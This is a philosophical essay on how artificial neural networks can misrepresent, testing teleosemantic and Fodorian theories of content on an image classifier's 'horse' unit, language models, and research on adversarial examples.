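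A commenter on the dialogue questions whether training puts pressure on any particular component. The commenter suggests that a network could recognise objects perfectly with units that each respond to a horse, a night cow, a submarine or the back leg of a tarantula, provided there were enough of them and they were neatly arranged. Gradient descent calculates a change for every weight, so it does put pressure on each component, but that pressure depends on what the other components do. Suppose one unit fires on horses and tarantula legs, and a second fires only on tarantula legs and cancels the first unit's effect on the score. Training then has little effect on the first unit's response to tarantula legs. If the unit fires on a tarantula, it isn't failing to do something it was trained to do. So we can't assume that a unit has a simple function just because the whole network has a simple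 task. To identify the unit's function, we would need to know how its own weights came to have their values.

It is also unclear when a unit acquires a function. At the start of training the weights are random and no unit has a function, but by the end some units may have one. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what determines content in a system already organised to use its states as guides, but not how such a system arises. This objection doesn't affect the horse unit at the end of training, but it makes claims about error early in training much harder to assess.

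### Identical weights without the history

If content depends on history, two identical networks can differ in what they represent. Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987) is the standard illustration. As Landau and Keren retell it, lightning hits a swamp and by chance forms an exact physical copy of a person. The copy behaves like an ordinary person but has no evolutionary or personal past, so a purely historical theory implies that its inner states represent nothing.

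Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a version for language models, in which an untrained model's random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained one. They accept that the untrained model's states represent nothing, because without a history of selection there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs successes and others failures. In another version, a model goes through only the first phase of training, on predicting text, but happens to end up with the weights of a model that also went through later phases. Its states would have only the content that the first phase can provide.

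By the same reasoning, a chance duplicate of the horse network would not contain a misrepresentation when it output "horse" for the cow at night, although the trained network would. An engineer would report the same bug in both. This difference is uncomfortable if we attribute representations to explain what a network does, since the two networks do the same things.

Ordinary copies of a trained network don't have this problem. A downloaded copy keeps the original's functions because its weights come from the original's training, much as a heart's structure comes from genes copied from ancestors whose hearts pumped.

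According to Landau and Keren, Shea holds that Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires some as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a chance duplicate of a language model could likewise acquire functions from even a brief period of further training. But a duplicate network whose weights stay fixed doesn't learn from feedback, so it could classify photographs for years without representing anything. And if its weights were already close to ideal, further training would hardly change them. Leaving a weight unchanged would then have to count as stabilising it, and a training run that changed almost nothing would turn meaningless activations into representations.

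*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes to drop etiological functions, which come from a thing's causal history. On this proposal, a system has the "deployment function" of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component has the function of doing whatever contributes to that. Hurshman (2024) argued that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers have no beliefs about how those components work. The abstract answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because its minerals form fracture-resistant plates. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but forming them contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

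Deployment functions give the chance duplicate a content as soon as someone uses it to find horses. They also explain why engineers care more about a network's present job than about its training. But if a road authority used the network to warn drivers of large animals, the same firing on the same cow would stop being an error. That may suit engineers, but Steve describes the aim of the philosophical project as explaining how a system can be wrong "by its own lights", with no outside interpreter to supply the standard, and deployment functions don't achieve this.

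### The frog and the fly

The main objection to teleosemantics, which philosophers call the problem of functional indeterminacy, is that functions may be no more specific than correlations. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Fodor's 1990 version. A frog has a visual state that helped its ancestors to eat flies, so the state seems to represent flies. But suppose that all the flies around those ancestors were small, dark, flying things, and vice versa. Catching small, dark, flying things then helped the ancestors exactly as much as catching flies did. A frog that snaps at a flying pellet has made an error if the content is "fly", but not if it is "small, dark, flying thing".

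For a network, the objection follows almost directly from how training works. The final weights depend on the starting weights, the training images, their labels and the details of the algorithm, including the order of the images. If two properties belong to exactly the same training images, every step of training is the same whichever property we say it rewarded. If the training set has no cows at night, the horses still push w upwards, and there are no cows at night to subtract from the total. The total is therefore the same for "horse" and for "horse or cow at night". A commenter on the dialogue makes the same point about brains, arguing that if none of our ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution never selected against mistaking one for a horse. Real training sets often contain such coincidences, such as an animal that nearly always appears against the same background.

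One reply is that selection is a causal process, and when two properties coincide, one of them may have no effect on what is selected. Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) describes a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through holes. If the smallest balls are all green, the green balls end up at the bottom, but because they are small. In the same way, every training image that had the property "horse or cow at night" had it because it showed a horse. The second half of the disjunction never lowered the loss, so it explains nothing about the weights. This seems to me a good reason to reject the bare disjunction, but a theory that considers only how often things occur together can't use it.

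The reply is weaker against the outline. The outline caused the unit to fire and the horse made the label correct, so both are part of the causal explanation of why w grew. Neander and Millikan settle such cases by choosing different parts of the explanation. For the frog, Millikan's choice gives the content "food", because the frog's stomach benefited only when the frog swallowed food. For a network, the same choice may not give "horse", because the loss compares the output with a label that a person attached to the photograph. If the annotators had labelled every mule "horse", firing on mules would have lowered the loss too. Strictly speaking, the downstream system needed a picture that the annotators would call a horse. This makes no difference while the annotators are accurate, but if they systematically label some other animal "horse", the unit's function includes firing on that animal.

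In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière call worries about determinacy misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations rather than metaphysics. They have a point, since biologists can explain how frogs feed without choosing between "fly" and "small, dark, flying thing". But whether a unit's response to the cow at night is an error depends on which candidate content we choose, so a researcher who counts the unit's errors has to choose one.

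The commenter who raised the point about ancestors suggests looking at later consequences instead. If firing at the cow leads to an early death, or to a friend pointing out the horns, then selection or learning will act against it, and we can call it a malfunction now. If nothing ever acts against it, the state is a horse-or-cow-at-night detector. For a network, this would make the content of today's activation depend on whether an engineer retrains the network next month. It would also mean that if nobody corrected the network again, it would make no errors, however badly it performed.

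Engineers can reduce the indeterminacy, at least in the next network they train. If they add examples labelled "cow" that show cows at night, the properties "horse" and "horse or cow at night" no longer coincide in the training set, and the training history favours "horse". Any finite training set will leave some pairs of properties that always occur together, but a more varied set leaves fewer.

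### Words or the things they describe

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Suppose that one of its features fires on passages about horses, and that it fires on a witness statement that mistakes a cow in a dark field for a horse. If the feature's function is to indicate that a passage is about horses, it has performed that function, and the model can use it to predict words like "mane". But the feature is wrong if its function is to indicate that there was a horse in the field.

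Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training on text could give a model functions concerning the world, because representing the world may be an efficient way to predict words. Some grasp of physics, for example, would help a model predict the text of a physics book. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting tokens, from its ultimate functions, the broader things it achieves by predicting them. They point out that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model that tracks the situation can therefore predict text with fewer resources than one that memorises sentences, so training favours states that track the world.

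Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When Li and colleagues altered those activations, the predicted moves changed too. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that the model represents the board. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues tested models on Othello, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that models that do well on the existing tests can differ greatly in how coherent their internal models are.

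Othello is a poor test of whether a function concerns text or the world, though. The moves in an accurate transcript completely determine the position on the board, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a property of the text. With the witness statement, a state could track what the text says without tracking the field, because a sentence about the field can be false.

Coelho Mollo and Millière put more weight on the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one that contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. An algorithm called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable. Internal states survive this process because they carry information that helps the model give true answers, so their standard of success depends on the world. Grindrod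 (2024) objects that it would be odd for meaning to depend on such a marginal procedure, since it isn't what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that performance is a separate matter, and that a small amount of training can introduce a new standard of correctness.

That answer is partly convincing, but functional indeterminacy affects it too. The algorithm receives the judges' preferences, not the facts, so if the judges share a false belief, training rewards answers that agree with it. Cases where the judges are wrong are also the only ones in which "true" and "true according to the judges" differ. Checking answers against experiments or records would help, because the training signal would then depend less on people's opinions.

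Other philosophers think that text is the wrong kind of connection to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that a language model's links to the world are inherited, unlike the close coupling between animals and their surroundings that teleosemantics describes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models acquire their states by predicting text, without the embodied action, social participation or inquiry aimed at truth that theories of this kind regard as decisive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people also depend on indirect connections. Most of us can think about enriched uranium, for example, without ever having been near it.

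Training a model on images does not necessarily give it functions concerning the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, has such functions, because the only standard in its training was making the right matches. By that argument, whether the horse network has them depends on how we describe its training. If its task was to say what is in a photograph, its standard concerns animals, but if its task was to reproduce labels, the same doubt applies to it as to CLIP.

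In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about applying theories of biological representation to networks. They suggest that the best theory for networks may be substantially different, and that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien" because its training and conditions of success are so unlike ours. If the horse unit's function concerns a property we have no word for, scoring it against the label "horse" would count some correct activations as errors and miss some real errors.

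### Errors as bad predictions

Some readers of the dialogue think functions are unnecessary. One commenter proposes that firing a horse neuron at a cow in the dark is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight will show. "Horse or cow at night" accurately describes the state of someone who expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability. Someone who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. The commenter also objects that we can be right or wrong about things that never mattered to our ancestors' survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet. Teleosemantics can answer that objection by appealing to functions that come from learning.

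The two approaches give different results for the horse network. When the training set includes the 50 cows at night, the network learns to give "horse" a probability of 0.89 whenever the unit fires, which is exactly how often a horse is present. The downstream system therefore treats the firing as good but imperfect evidence, and its predictions are as accurate as that evidence allows. The commenter's test gives us little reason to call the unit's firing at a cow a mistake, although it is one on Millikan's theory. When the training set has no cows at night, nothing in the data stops w from growing, so the probability climbs towards 1 and the network confidently misclassifies the first cow it is shown at night. This is clearly a mistake by the commenter's test, but it is also the case in which functional indeterminacy is a problem for teleosemantics.

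But a prediction also needs something to make it right or wrong. An expectation of brown fur is itself a representation, so the proposal explains one state's error by another's. The explanation can end with the next token in a language model, or with the label in the horse network, because the prediction either matches it or doesn't. Yet the horse network's outputs count as predictions of a label only because training compared them with labels, or because people now use them that way. The proposal therefore requires the output to have a function, even if the horse unit doesn't need one.

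Another commenter warns that the error may come from the researcher's tools. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activation vectors into simpler parts. If a "cat" feature found this way fires on a raccoon, the original network may be misrepresenting the raccoon as a cat, or the autoencoder may have picked out a slightly wrong direction. The commenter adds that later layers may correct an imperfect cat detector in an earlier layer, so a faulty feature doesn't show that the network as a whole misrepresents the raccoon. John's advice to study what training optimised for applies to the original network, so researchers have to establish that a feature belongs to that network before they ask what its function is.

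## What is Fodor's asymmetric dependence, and does it solve the problem?

Fodor replaced the crude causal theory with one that mentions neither functions nor training. He proposed that the wrong causes of a state are parasitic on the right one. Cows at night set off the horse unit only because horses do, whereas horses would set it off whatever happened with cows. He introduced this idea in *Psychosemantics* and developed it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). Applied to the horse unit, its conditions are:

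1. It is a law that horses cause the unit to fire.
2. Other things, such as cows at night, also cause it to fire.
3. If horses did not cause the unit to fire, none of those other things would either.
4. If any of those other things stopped causing the unit to fire, horses would still do so.

If all four hold, the unit represents horses, and its firing on a cow at night is an error. Philosophers call this asymmetric dependence, because the cow link depends on the horse link but not the other way round. Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of paging people by name, which requires that people have names, though they could have names without anyone ever paging them.

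Fodor's laws can have exceptions. Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, compares them to the laws of geology, which hold other things being equal. Fodor also intends his conditions to be sufficient but not necessary for content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that theories of this kind usually allow that representations of abstract things, such as addition, get their content in some other way.

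### Breaking one link at a time

Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, explains "depends" in terms of possible situations, which are nearer to the actual one the less they differ from it. The theory then requires a situation in which only horses set off the unit, and this situation must be nearer than any in which other things set it off and horses don't. The comparison is needed because there is always some remote situation in which the unit represents cows, and there cows set it off and horses don't. Fodor distrusted this translation. He took laws as basic and talked about possible situations only because he had no better way to put it.

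Suppose that cows at night activate the horse unit because darkness hides their horns and leaves a horse-like outline. To break the cow link alone, we could imagine a unit that also detects faint traces of horns. To break the horse link alone, we would have to imagine a unit that ignores horses but still responds to cows that look like them. The first situation seems closer to the actual one, so the theory supports treating the response to cows as an error. It also rules out "horse or cow at night" as what the unit represents. If horses stopped activating the unit, cows at night would stop too, and the disjunctive law that either one activates it would fail. But that law could also fail because only cows at night stopped activating the unit, in which case horses still would.

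A second unit might receive signals from two separate detectors, one for horses and one for cows at night, and fire when either is active. Either link could break without the other. Cummins notes in *Covariance II* that the links have equal status in such cases, so Fodor's theory assigns the unit a disjunctive content, "horse or cow at night". The two units could fire on the same 450 of the 1,000 test photographs. Every probability and measure of information would then be the same for both, but the first would misrepresent cows at night and the second would not. No theory that relies only on those statistics can distinguish the two cases, which is the strongest point in Fodor's favour.

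### Why Fodor left out history and function

Fodor thought that theories based on a learning period, good viewing conditions or normal functioning underestimated how many things can cause a state even when nothing is wrong. In Boghossian's example, someone's musing about horses causes a thought about cows, though the person has made no mistake and no mechanism has malfunctioned. A theory that idealises away every unwanted cause would therefore have to idealise away thinking as well as error, which asymmetric dependence doesn't need to do. Asymmetric dependence also handles the question about Fido, because the question makes people think of dogs only because dogs themselves can.

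Fodor objected to appeals to functions because of the indeterminacy he illustrated with the frog and the fly, and also because he doubted that evolution always favours mechanisms that track the truth. He thought it might favour some that hide it.

Fodor required the dependence to hold between laws at a given moment, regardless of which arose first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at food and later at a bell that had accompanied it. The bell came to have this effect only because food already did, but salivation doesn't mean "food". Fodor's requirement excludes this case because the bell's effect depends on food's only through the dog's past learning. A state represents horses only if breaking its link to horses now would immediately break its links to its other causes.

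Cummins considers it ad hoc to restrict the theory to present laws. He imagines a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that Broomhilda, who has never seen one, learns to catch them by practising on shrews. Her inner state became connected to shrews because the tribe wanted mice, and to mice because she trained on shrews. Historically, each connection depends on the other, yet Cummins thinks the state means "mouse". The ad hoc charge seems weak, since Pavlov's bell gives an independent reason to set history aside. But Broomhilda couldn't tell a mouse from a shrew, and the restriction doesn't explain why her state would mean "mouse" rather than "shrew".

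### Does the dependence run only one way?

Between an animal and the state there is always an appearance. Cummins uses this to show that each link can break in more than one place. His animals are mice and shrews, but the argument carries over:

| What changes | Do horses still cause the state? | Do cows at night? |
|---|---|---|
| Cows at night no longer look like horses | Yes | No |
| Horses no longer look like horses | No | Yes |
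| The horse-like look no longer causes the state | No | No |

Fodor's theory requires that cows stop causing the state whenever horses do. This holds if their shared look stops causing the state, but not if a disease changes the appearance of every horse. The theory also requires that horses keep causing the state when cows stop. This holds if cows at night change their appearance, but not if the shared look stops causing the state. According to Cummins, the theory therefore works only if we imagine one kind of change when we ask about horses and another when we ask about cows. He admits that he has no decisive argument against doing this, but he thinks a definition this contrived no longer explains why the state means what it does. Greenberg argues similarly in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* that the link that is supposed to fix the content can break without the others, because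 part of its mechanism isn't shared.

Comparing possible situations avoids switching rules. The comparison depends only on whether the situation in which cows at night look different is closer to the actual one than the situation in which horses look different. Fodor has a reasonable case for the night cow. Cows have the misleading look only in the dark, so a street lamp would remove it, whereas horses would have to change in every light. But mice and shrews look alike even at noon, and the theory gives no reason to think that a change in one is smaller than a change in the other.

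### Which situation is nearest?

Putnam objects that the dependence may run both ways. If pictures of cats no longer prompted people to say "cat", the reason might be that most people didn't know what cats look like, and then cats wouldn't prompt most people to say it either. Putnam allows that Fodor could require only that cats sometimes prompt the word, since a few biologists would still recognise them. He thinks "soldier" is a harder case. If people pretending to be soldiers stopped prompting the word, the most likely explanation would be that its meaning had changed, and then real soldiers wouldn't prompt it either. Fodor could imagine people who detect every impostor, but Putnam thinks such people would be very unlike us, and that their knowledge already presupposes an ability to refer to things.

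Fodor's fullest reply concerns a case from philosophy of language, in which a liquid called XYZ looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. Suppose both H₂O and XYZ would make someone think "water". Fodor compares a situation in which only H₂O has this effect with one in which only XYZ does. In both, people must be able to tell the liquids apart. But the XYZ situation also requires a change in people's intentions, because they actually intend "water" to cover whatever is the same kind of stuff as their local samples, which are H₂O. The H₂O situation is therefore closer to the actual world, so "water" means H₂O.

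Boghossian replies that one liquid may be much easier to detect than the other. A tiny change to the human nose might give XYZ an unmistakable smell, while only a large physical change would do the same for H₂O. The XYZ situation would then require a small physical change and a small change of intention, while the H₂O situation would require a large physical change. To count the H₂O situation as nearer, Fodor would have to give intentions extra weight. He can't do that, because intentions have contents, and his theory is supposed to explain content without presupposing it.

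This objection still holds, and it applies to the horse unit too. If every horse in the test set stands in daylight, a version of the unit that also required darkness would still respond to the 50 cows at night but to none of the 400 horses. It is hard to see why adding a response to darkness should count as a bigger change than adding a response to horns. Saying that a unit for horses ought to keep responding to horses assumes the content that the comparison was meant to establish.

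### Does the theory presuppose meaning?

Fodor wanted to explain content in physical terms, and Baker's *Has content been naturalized?* (1991) tests his theory partly on whether it does so. His conditions don't use words such as "means" or "refers", but critics object that meaning may still be what makes them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why foxes should be able to produce a particular chemical event in the brain only because dogs can. The obvious answer is that the event means "dog" and we mistake foxes for dogs. If so, the dependence comes from the meaning and can't explain it. Cummins likewise argues that a state caused by a shrew is wrong because the state means "mouse", and that it would still be wrong if the dependence ran both ways.

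Fodor's general answer to such worries in *Psychosemantics* is that his theory requires a reliable connection between the world and the mind, but it doesn't matter how the mind achieves it. The mechanism may involve inferences from other beliefs, but the theory doesn't have to mention them. Cummins responds with the example of caloric, the heat fluid of early physics. We could define caloric as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. This definition isn't circular, but it doesn't help us understand what caloric is.

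The objection is weaker for perceptual states than for thoughts. Horses and cows seen at night activate the horse unit through the same outline, so we can explain in purely physical terms why removing one link tends to remove the other. But the shared outline doesn't explain why the cow link should depend on the horse link rather than the reverse. The most natural explanation is that the unit is for detecting horses, but Fodor can't appeal to that without bringing back functions or meaning.

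The conditions may also hold where nothing has any meaning. Heat melts candles. Radiators and sunny windowsills melt them too, but only because heat does, and if radiators ran too cool to melt a candle, heat still would. By Fodor's conditions, a melting candle means "heat". The restriction to present laws doesn't exclude this case as it does Pavlov's bell, because the dependence here holds under present laws. Fodor could answer that the conditions apply only to symbols. As Cummins explains, Fodor assumes that the mind contains language-like representations and asks what gives the basic ones their content. That answer works for thoughts, but we would need some other reason to treat a state in a network as a symbol before applying the conditions to it.

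### Look-alikes and electrodes

Jade is either of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart. At that time, anything that stopped jadeite from causing the thought "jade" would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that neither link depends asymmetrically on the other, so the thought can't mean "jadeite" alone or "nephrite" alone. It can't mean "jade" either, because the link from jade in general would also fail if either of those links did.

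Boghossian makes the problem worse with ABC, a liquid that differs from water in ways nobody could detect. Fodor responded by adding the condition that a state represents something only if that thing has actually caused the state. If ABC exists only on Pluto, it has never made anyone think "water", so the new condition excludes it. But the condition also implies that the concept of a unicorn can't be simple, because unicorns have never caused anything. The condition also doesn't help if traces of ABC in lakes and rivers have sometimes caused the thought. Boghossian holds that ABC would then be an impurity, like iron pyrites in a sample of gold, and that "water" still wouldn't refer to it.

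The added condition also makes content depend partly on history. On the original version of the theory, a chance duplicate of a trained network would represent horses immediately, since the same laws would hold of it. With the condition, it would represent nothing until it was first exposed to a horse. This is far less history than teleosemantics requires, but Fodor can no longer claim that his theory does without it.

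Some rival contents necessarily apply in the same situations. For example, wherever there is a cow, there are also undetached parts of a cow. Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, argues that the proposed causal and functional relations connect a mental state to these odd alternatives as much as to cows. Asymmetric dependence doesn't distinguish them, because neither link can break without the other. This is a problem for explaining the precise content of human thoughts, but it matters less for judging errors, since "cow" and "undetached cow parts" are true of the same photographs.

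Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a different objection in 1994, about causes that bypass the senses. An electrode could produce almost any brain state, including one that dogs normally cause, and it would do so even if dogs had no effect on that state. The electrode's effect doesn't depend on the effect of dogs, as the theory requires, and the same problem would arise for other states, so the theory's conditions would rarely hold. Overwriting a network's activation would have the same effect as the electrode, but a defender could count only causes that act through the input. That restriction can be stated without referring to contents, and it seems a fair repair.

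### The light pattern

Dogs affect a person's visual states only through patterns of light on the retina. Suppose, unrealistically, that all dogs produce a single pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the pattern then meets Fodor's conditions better than dogs do. If the pattern stopped causing the state, dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop causing the state and the pattern would still cause it. The dog link depends on the pattern link and not the other way round, so by Fodor's account the state means the light pattern. Philosophers call this the problem of proximal stimuli, another form of the distance problem.

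Real dogs produce many patterns of light and sound, so the link between dogs and the state does not depend on any single pattern. If one doggish look stopped causing the state, other looks and sounds would still connect it to dogs. But no pattern's link to the state depends on the dog link either, because each pattern would still cause the state if dogs changed. Since there is no link on which all the others depend, Fodor's theory assigns the state no content.

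A critic can combine the patterns into one long disjunction, on which the dog link does depend. Fodor replies that no such list could ever be complete, because with suitable background beliefs, almost any glimpse or whiff can lead someone to think of a cow. He also holds that a simple concept can't refer to an open-ended disjunction. Boghossian doubts this reply but accepts it for the sake of argument. In *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge both of Fodor's reasons for thinking his theory avoids the problem.

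Boghossian also argues that background beliefs are a problem for Fodor. He says that asymmetric dependence requires some situation in which only magpies can cause the thought "magpie". Otherwise nothing would single out magpies over more complicated combinations of causes. Fodor replied that such situations would break the actual laws, so he wasn't claiming that they could occur. Boghossian grants this, but thinks that nobody could specify such a situation without mentioning beliefs. Someone who believes that Australia has no currawongs may see one there and take it for a magpie. Endlessly many other beliefs could lead to the same mistake, and the situation would have to exclude them all.

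An image classifier that processes each photograph once has no such beliefs. This removes Boghossian's difficulty, but it also removes Fodor's defence against the proximal stimulus. Horses affect the horse unit only through the pixel arrays that make it fire, and those arrays would still make it fire if horses changed. By Fodor's conditions, the unit therefore represents membership of that set of arrays. It can then never misrepresent, because any array that makes it fire belongs to the set.

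To protect the theory, we could stipulate that contents must concern things in front of the camera, as Boghossian does to move on to his other objections. That would exclude the pixels but not the large four-legged outline, which a cow at night also has. If the outline stopped setting off the unit, horses would stop too, but if horses changed shape, other animals with that outline would still set it off. So Fodor's theory gives a good reason to reject "horse or cow at night", but it favours "large four-legged outline" over "horse". If the unit has that content, its response to the cow is correct.

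## Do adversarial examples make a network misrepresent what it sees?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network classifies it wrongly. In the best-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon after an alteration that people couldn't see. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a cow in daylight in this way. The horse unit, which was inactive for the original, now has an activation of 8.2, and the network outputs "horse". A cow at night looks something like a horse, which is why "large four-legged outline" is such a strong rival to "horse" as the content of the unit, but this altered photograph still looks like a cow to people. Some experiments suggest that the unit has nevertheless responded to something that really is correlated with horses, which makes it less clear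 that the firing is an error.

### How tiny changes add up

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method of making adversarial examples. The attacker uses gradient descent, as in training, but changes the pixels instead of the weights. At each step the attacker calculates how a slight change to each pixel value would affect the network's output, then adjusts the values to make "horse" more probable. A limit, ε, keeps every value close to its original on the scale from 0 to 255.

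These changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing one number by a single level shifts the sum inside the horse unit by 0.00003. If the effects add up, changing every number by two levels in the direction that raises the sum increases it by about 9, enough to take it from 0 past 8.2. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

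Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to such images in 2013. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that earlier researchers tended to see them as aberrations caused by the number of dimensions in the input or by statistical accidents in the training data. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, quotes a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who worried that networks build "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data" but is exposed as a fake by improbable inputs. On this view, the horse unit's activation correlates with horses in ordinary photographs but has no dependable meaning elsewhere, which fits the error reading.

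An image made to fool one network often gets the same wrong label from other networks with different weights and training sets. Buckner notes that this is hard to explain if each network has merely learned the noise in its own training data.

Later networks are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adding perturbed images to the training data, called adversarial training, only reduces the vulnerability. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong classifiers trained this way. The best labels 79.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 62.3% when the images are adversarially perturbed.

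### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many adversarial examples are not aberrations at all. They use "feature" for any function f that assigns a number to an input, so a feature in their sense is a pattern in the image and need not be a unit or direction in the network. They take labels y of +1 and −1 and scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their definitions are:

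- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least some positive number ρ, so that the feature goes with the label.
- A feature is robustly useful if the average is still at least some positive number γ after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to each input.
- A useful, non-robust feature goes with the label on ordinary inputs, but a permitted change can destroy or reverse the connection.

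For example, let y be +1 for horses and −1 for an equal number of other images. Suppose an outline feature is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. The average product of feature and label is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If an attacker can shift the feature by at most 0.1, the average is still at least 0.7, so the outline is robustly useful. Now suppose a fine texture matches the label 95% of the time, for an average of 0.9, but the attacker can shift it by 2. The average can then fall to −1.1, which means the texture points to the wrong class. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, so the network will probably learn to use the texture.

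To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues carried out the following experiment:

1. They trained a network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They chose a wrong class for each training photograph and perturbed the photograph until the network assigned that class to it. A picture of a dog might now be classified as a cat.
3. They relabelled each perturbed photograph with the wrong class, so that the picture of the dog now had the label "cat".
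4. They trained a new network on these photographs alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. One version of the experiment used a wrong label chosen at random for each photograph. Another used a fixed rule that gave every photograph in a class the same wrong label. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which is based on a larger collection. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

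| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, wrong class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because, if it relabelled every dog as "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats. To recognise ordinary cats, the new network must have learned from something in the perturbations that ordinary pictures of cats also contain.

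The same idea would explain why adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule photographs. The better a design then did on ordinary test photographs, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network also fooled networks of that design trained on ordinary photographs.

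This is the best case for the tracking reading. If the altered photograph of the cow contains a fine texture that correlates with horses in ordinary photographs, the horse unit may have registered the texture correctly. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any equally predictive pattern. But the experiment shows only that the texture exists and that networks can use it, not that the unit represents the texture. The altered photograph shares a texture with photographs of horses, just as the cow at night shares a horse's outline, and we still have to decide whether the unit represents that shared property or horses.

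### Perturbations that teach nothing

Critics soon asked how much of the new network's accuracy came from patterns that people can't see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint robust features in the perturbations could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version. Buckner reports Eric Wallace's objection that the experiment was a case of distillation, in which one network learns from another, since the wrong labels came from a network that had learned from correct ones. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried the information. That reply is stronger for the fixed rule, because the visible features then point to the wrong answer.

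Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that carry no such information. He trained a target network f and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, on CIFAR-10. He then searched for perturbed images x that minimised

L(f, x, wrong class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, right class)

where L is the loss. A low total means that the image fools the target network while the other ten still classify it correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule that replaced each class by the next one on the list. In the table, the perturbations obey a limit on the change to each pixel value.

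| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on relabelled images: gives ordinary photographs the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on relabelled images: gives ordinary photographs the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the correct classes from Nakkiran's perturbations. It mostly learned to match the visible shapes with their shifted names, as a person would. But his perturbations fooled the target network almost as often as the standard ones did. If the altered cow contains such a perturbation, the horse unit hasn't responded to a texture that goes with horses. On the tracking reading, the unit must instead track a property such as "horse or image altered to fool this particular network".

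Nakkiran also trained a network to tell black images from white ones, after adding a little noise to the pixels and giving 10% of the images the wrong label. A simple classifier can do this task perfectly and withstand very large perturbations. But once the network matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel by 0.01, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, reversed its answer on almost every test image. The images contained no fragile pattern that went with the label. The network had become fragile by memorising the wrong labels, and it was robust when Nakkiran stopped training early.

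Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, as their explanation of transfer would predict. The two sides therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Nakkiran concluded that the standard attack finds features, but that bugs are abundant too.

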